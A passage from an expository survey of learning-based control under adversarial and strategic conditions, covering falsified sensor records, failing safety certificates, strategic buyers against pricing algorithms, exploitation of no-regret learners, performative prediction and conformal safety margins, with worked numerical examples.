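Secret probing works only if each probe stays secret for as long as it affects the plant. If the attacker sees each probe one step late and adds c e(t−1) to the next disturbance, the estimate of b remains correct. But Hazan and colleagues' method calculates a − bk by dividing the plant's response after two steps by its response after one step, and that ratio is now off by c/b. In the room at gain 0.8, c = 0.25 would change the estimate of a − bk from 0.5 to 1.0. Someone who can read the actuator signal and knows the controller can recover the probe by subtracting the controller's output from the signal.

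Keeping a secret copy of the probes also protects the input record and would have stopped nearly all the failures in Russo and Proutiere's experiments. It does not by itself stop Digge and colleagues' attack, which leaves the inputs unchanged. Authenticated sensors would stop that attack, because if each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, the engineer can detect any later change to the stored record. But the signature remains valid if someone heats the sensor with a lamp. Signing also doesn't help against hostile disturbances, because the records are accurate in that case. Russo suggests encryption and watermarking, which puts a hidden signal into the data, but does not test either.

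Robust estimation is meant to recover a model of the plant from partly false data. Russo cites 2016 work by Showkatbakhsh and co-workers showing that one can recover a model useful for stabilising the plant if the number of falsified sensors is limited and the plant meets certain observability conditions. An attacker who can alter every record does not leave enough genuine data for this.

If some records are falsified, the real plant can still be in the set of plants that fit the records with disturbances no larger than W. Russo proves that this happens exactly when the false records, interpreted with the real a and b, imply disturbances within that limit. The engineer can assume a larger W to allow for falsification, but the set then contains more plants and the controller must be more cautious. If W is large enough to allow a shift of 2, there may be no gain that stabilises every plant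 in the set.

A backup controller that does not depend on the learned model can limit the damage when the stored data are false but the live measurements are correct. If false records give the reactor a = 0.1 instead of 2.1, the engineer chooses a gain of 0.05, and the real reactor doubles every deviation at each step. A deviation of 0.5 degrees grows to 1 degree after one step and 2 degrees after two. With cooling limited to one unit of input, the backup u = −x can still recover the reactor at 1 degree, but no controller can recover it at 2 degrees. The system therefore has to switch to the backup well inside the 3-degree limit, at a threshold verified without the false records. If the attacker also controls the live sensor, the backup receives false measurements too and may never take over.

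### Which safety certificates fail

A stability certificate calculated from false records applies to the plant those records describe rather than the real one, as in Digge and colleagues' simulation. A predictive safety filter that uses the learned model has the same weakness. With a = 0.1, it would predict that a deviation of 2.5 degrees shrinks to 0.25 without cooling. In the real reactor, the deviation would grow to 5.25 degrees, or to 3.25 even with full cooling.

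Safe sets depend on the readings. LoSBO, described earlier, guarantees safety if no measurement is wrong by more than E. Suppose E is 0.1, the slope limit is 2 and the real margin at the measured setting is 0.3. If the reading is falsified to 1.1, LoSBO certifies a setting half a unit away, where the real margin may be −0.7. SafeOpt's confidence bounds also fail, because they assume measurement errors follow a known noise model. A guaranteed floor on output fails if someone inflates the production records. If the records overstate output by 10 per cent, an option that really produces 87 units an hour appears to meet a floor of 95.

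Hostile disturbances can invalidate some certificates even when every record is accurate. Hutchinson and colleagues' chance constraints rely on the disturbances being normally distributed and independent of the controller's choices. Robust constraints remain valid as long as the disturbances stay within their assumed size and the set of possible plants contains the real one.

Fixed input limits, like those that protected the room in the previous section, need no data during operation if the equipment itself enforces them. But someone still has to establish beforehand, from trustworthy evidence, that the plant is one that such limits can protect, like the room and unlike the reactor.

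## From 2013: people and programs that respond to being learned from

Unlike the attackers in the previous section, who falsified data to damage the plant, a strategic party misleads a learner only when doing so gets it a better outcome. For example, a customer who expects today's purchase to raise tomorrow's price has a reason to refuse to buy. Signed records don't protect the learner, because the customer really did refuse.

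Economists studied this problem long before designers of learning programs did. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical model of an economy cannot reliably predict the effect of a new policy, because people form their expectations under the old policy and revise them when it changes. A model of a plant that doesn't adapt to its controller may also suit only some controllers, but in Lucas's case the plant is the economy, and its behavior changes with the policy.

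In 1980 Martin Weitzman analysed the ratchet effect, in which good output today raises tomorrow's target. Suppose a factory manager gains £10 for each unit above target and loses £10 for each unit below it. Every year the planner moves the target halfway towards the latest output. One extra unit this year earns £10 but raises the target by 0.5 units next year, 0.25 the year after, and so on. These higher targets reduce later bonuses by £10 in total, so a manager who values future bonuses as much as present ones gains nothing by producing the extra unit.

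### A buyer who refuses on purpose

Suppose a buyer values an item at 1 and can buy one in each of 1,000 rounds. The seller does not know this value and tests a price of 0.8 for the first 100 rounds. If the buyer accepts, the price stays at 0.8. If the buyer refuses, the seller charges 0.4 for the remaining 900 rounds.

An honest buyer, who accepts any price below 1, gains 0.2 per round, or 200 in total, and the seller earns 800. A buyer who refuses the first 100 offers gives up 20 but then gains 0.6 in each remaining round, or 540 in total, and the seller earns 360.

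Refusing takes patience. If the buyer values each round's gain at g times the previous round's, refusal pays when

3g¹⁰⁰ > 1 + 2g¹⁰⁰⁰

which requires g to be above about 0.989. A firm that buys once a day and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year has a g of about 0.9999, so it would refuse.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studied this problem for online advertising. Many advertising auctions have only one bidder, so the publisher's minimum price is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may return thousands of times a day. Amin and colleagues point out that ordinary regret is useless here, because once the buyer has refused 0.8 and accepted 0.4, 0.4 looks like the better price and a seller who settles on it has low regret. They therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with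 what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. In the example that price is 1, so the refusing buyer causes a strategic regret of 640.

Their main theorem shows that for any pricing algorithm the seller announces, its strategic regret against some buyer is at least one twelfth of that buyer's horizon, which is the sum 1 + g + g² + … over the whole run. If the buyer does not discount, the regret is at least 83 over 1,000 rounds and 83,000 over a million, so the average loss per round stays at one twelfth or more however long the run is.

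The seller can do much better against impatient buyers. One algorithm starts at a price of 1 and lowers it slightly after each refusal. In a run of a million rounds, each step is about 0.1 per cent, so a buyer who refuses loses a purchase and lowers later prices only slightly. With g at 0.989, the buyer's horizon is about 92 rounds, and a buyer who values the item at 1 starts buying within about 90 rounds, at a price of at least 0.91. In a run of only 1,000 rounds, the steps have to be 3 per cent, and the guaranteed price falls to about a quarter of the item's value.

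As evidence that real buyers behave strategically, Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, who found such behaviour in search advertising auctions and concluded that it reduced the seller's revenue. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys the ways bidders can manipulate a seller who learns from their past bids.

### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

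Buyers can learn too, and then the seller or a competitor can exploit them. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a rival can gain from knowing that the other player uses a no-regret algorithm, one whose average regret shrinks to zero. A slightly simplified version of their example has these payoffs, with the rival's first and the learner's second:

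| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Rival plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The rival wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If the rival announced how often it would play each row, the learner would choose Right only if the rival played Bottom at most half the time. The rival would then average no more than 0. Zero is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a rule and letting the other player respond.

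Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the column that would have earned it the most so far. The rival plays Top for the first 500 rounds. By then Left would have earned the learner 50 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. The rival then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead over Right after 50 rounds, but Middle takes all 500 to catch up, so the learner plays Right for the last 450 rounds. The rival earns 2 in each of those rounds, 900 in total.

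The learner ends with a total of 0. No single column would have earned it more over the whole run, so its regret is also 0.

Deng and colleagues prove that a rival can do this to any algorithm that nearly always chooses among the options with the best past totals. Several standard algorithms have this property, including multiplicative weights and EXP3. The mistake shows up in a stricter measure, swap regret, which is what the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it was played. Here, playing Middle each time it played Right would have earned the learner 450. If the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the rival's long-run average cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. Learners with only two actions already have this protection, as do learners in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

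The rival treats the learner as a plant, the system being controlled, with the learner's running totals as the state and the rival's moves as the inputs. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) uses this view to study which states a rival can reach if it knows the game and the learning rule. One of its motivating examples is a seller who steers competitors' pricing programs towards prices that suit the seller.

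*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that calculating the rival's best plan can be very hard. This difficulty gives learners limited protection, because the two-phase plan above needed almost no calculation. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) presents defensive bidding algorithms that limit the revenue an auctioneer can extract by adapting the auction to how bidders learn.

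### Retraining on people who respond

A learner can also change its data when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that charges high interest to applicants it considers risky makes them more likely to default.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 when the bank treats them alike. If the bank's model predicts 0.5 + θ for one group and 0.5 − θ for the other, its decisions move the true probabilities to

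0.5 ± (0.2 + 0.2θ)

Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the predictions of 0.75 and 0.25 are exactly right for the borrowers the model has influenced, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

A stable model is not always the best one. The stable model here, θ = 0.25, has an average squared error of 0.1875, while θ = 0.33 has an error of 0.1833. The second model predicts repayment probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17 for the two groups, but the true ones are 0.77 and 0.23. Its error is still lower because using it widens the gap between the groups' repayment rates, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Part of the bank's gain in accuracy comes from making the weaker group default more often.

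Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

εβ/γ < 1

where ε limits how far the data shift per unit of change in the model, β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Roughly, people must respond weakly enough. In the bank example each retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance.

When people respond abruptly to predictions, retraining can keep a model's predictions from settling. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so that students just below it do much better than those just above. In an extreme version, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Starting from 0, a model retrained only on the latest outcome alternates between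 0 and 1 forever. If it averages all outcomes so far, it predicts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, and settles near 0.5.

Farina and Perdomo prove that this works generally. If each prediction uses a model chosen at random from all those a no-regret algorithm has produced, then however people respond, no single fixed model would have done much better on the resulting data. But this comparison has the same weakness as ordinary regret. The seller who settled on 0.4 is also stable, because given the buyer's refusals, no other price would have earned more.

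*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can succeed even when the model strongly influences the outcome. If some component of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as a product's intrinsic quality, suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that component, however small it is. Whether this helps depends on what the component represents. For example, a buyer who refuses every price above 0.4, even though they value the product more highly, sends a stable but misleading signal.

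### When the response changes the dynamics

In a plant, the response can change how deviations grow or die out. Suppose that next door to the room from the first section, with b = 0.5, a second controller retunes itself whenever the first one changes. The fraction of a deviation that persists in the room then becomes a = 0.9 + ck, where k is the first controller's gain.

The engineer measures a and b exactly, by probing, and sets the gain to a/b to remove the whole deviation in one step. The neighbour then responds, and the closed-loop coefficient becomes c times the change in gain. Starting with the controller off and c = 0.25, the gain rises to 1.8 and the coefficient is 0.45 instead of 0. Repeated measurement and retuning bring the gain to 3.6, where the system settles. With c = 0.6, the first retuning gives a coefficient of 1.08, so deviations grow, and the second gives 1.30, even though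 the engineer's model was exact each time.

*Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) analyses the general problem for runs of fixed length, using the disturbance-based controllers of Agarwal and colleagues. If the plant is stable, a stable solution exists as long as the total response over the run is weak enough. If the plant is unstable, the responses early in the run have to be especially weak, because later steps amplify their effects. Cai and colleagues let the controller's policy affect only the random variation in how deviations persist, and keep the response to inputs and the basic feedback gain fixed.

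Choosing among several policies at random helps less here than in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two tests of stability. The local test evaluates alternative actions mainly in the states the current policies visit. A mixture of policies can always pass it, even if the environment responds abruptly. The global test compares the mixture with entirely different policies, which may visit other states. Mandal gives an example in which some policy passes the local test perfectly but every mixture fails the global one by a fixed amount.

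If the policy can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range, Mandal's algorithm is guaranteed to come within a certain distance of global stability, but the guarantee is loose. With a range of 0.01 and later rewards discounted by 10 per cent per step, that distance is of order 9, while the highest possible total reward is 10. The proven minimum distance for any algorithm with the same kind of feedback is of order 0.09, so better algorithms may exist.

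When several controllers share a plant, each is part of the others' dynamics. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) explains that a controller therefore cannot treat its uncertainty about the others as an outside disturbance. If a neighbour's input is proportional to the room's temperature deviation, it changes the coefficient *a*, and the size of the input has no fixed limit. The paper adds a penalty that lets each controller balance trusting the others to play their equilibrium strategies against preparing for the worst. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) extends this to problems with constraints and to runs of unlimited length. Both papers assume the dynamics are known. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (Barakat, 2025) starts with controllers that already stabilise the plant and lets them learn corrections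 while they run. They are guaranteed to track an equilibrium when they all have the same cost functions.

### How a learner can reply

A learner can commit to a rule. If the seller in the pricing example fixes the price at 0.8 for all 1,000 rounds, the buyer has no reason to refuse and the seller earns 800. But the seller must already know that 0.8 is a good price. Amin and colleagues point out that a seller who draws prices at random, regardless of the answers, will get honest answers even from a patient buyer and can soon estimate the buyer's value accurately. Once the buyer expects the seller to use that estimate, however, the buyer no longer benefits from answering honestly. A commitment to a fixed price is also hard to keep, because a seller who has seen 100 acceptances at 0.8 will be tempted to try 0.9.

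A buyer loses more by lying when the seller updates the price less often. To make lying unprofitable for a buyer who does not discount, the seller would have to keep the price at 0.8 for 667 of the 1,000 rounds before reacting to refusals. With g at 0.995, about 217 rounds are enough. Amin and colleagues' other algorithm uses this idea by dividing the run into phases of doubling length. It begins each phase by testing every price for a long time, both to estimate demand and to discourage lying. It then fixes the price for the rest of the phase, so the buyer's answers cannot affect it and the buyer loses nothing by answering honestly. However, the seller loses revenue on bad test prices and responds slowly if demand really changes.

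*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to find stable mixtures of predictive models using few deployments. It also shows that a single stable model can replace the mixture under the conditions of the original convergence theorem.

Randomised trials across many parties weaken the incentive further. Suppose 1,000 similar buyers each see the test price of 0.8, and the later price for everyone falls by 0.4 times the share who refuse. A buyer who refuses alone gives up 20 and saves 0.36. Refusing pays only for a buyer, or a group acting together, that makes up more than about 5.6 per cent of the market. If each buyer's price depends only on other buyers' answers, a single buyer has no incentive to refuse.

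A trial can still mislead when people behave differently once a policy becomes permanent. For example, shoppers may rush to buy during a one-week discount but buy no more than usual if the lower price is permanent. An operator also cannot run such a trial on a single neighbouring controller or one dominant customer.

The remaining option is to model the response. A bank that knew how strongly borrowers respond could skip the stable model and choose θ = 0.33 directly. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pursues this aim for policies that change their environment. Mandal notes that such methods need further assumptions about how regular the problem is. The learner must also estimate the response by varying its own policy, and a strategic party may react to that experiment too.

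### A safety margin measured under the old policy

Even a rough bound on the response can be useful for safety. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car that must keep its distance from a pedestrian. The car drives many times under its present policy, and the planner records how far the pedestrian strays from a predicted path. The planner then chooses a radius that covers 90 per cent of the runs and plans a route that stays outside it. This method, conformal prediction, gives a valid guarantee if later runs resemble the recorded ones.

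The new route violates that condition. A pedestrian who walked straight ahead when the car was far away may step aside when the car passes closer. The recorded radius, though correct for the old policy, can therefore be too small for the new one.

In simulation, methods that measured the radius only once used a value of about 0.54, and the pedestrian left the predicted region in nearly every run. A method that measured again after each change of policy, but made no allowance for the next change, failed almost as badly at first and recovered only once the policy had settled. The 90 per cent guarantee no longer held, although leaving the region did not necessarily mean a collision, because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car.

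Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for the largest effect that the change of policy could have on the pedestrian. If r is the present radius and q is the newly measured one, and q is smaller, the next radius is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

where κ limits how much the pedestrian's path can change per unit of change in the radius. With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the next radius is 1.04 metres instead of 0.8. In the car simulation the radius settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at the 90 per cent target throughout.

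In a second simulation, with drones, all the methods avoided every collision, including the methods without an allowance. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training, so they hardly reacted to the change of policy. The new method still earned the most reward, because it could safely shrink its radius from 8 metres to about 1. The method used κ = 0.6, although the proof of convergence requires κ below one third.

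The guarantee needs a correct limit on the pedestrian's response and a safe starting radius. It also assumes that pedestrians respond to the same driving in the same way in every episode. Pedestrians who learn over several weeks that the car always stops may begin to walk out in front of it, even if its policy has not changed. New measurements would eventually show this, but until then the car would drive with too small a margin.
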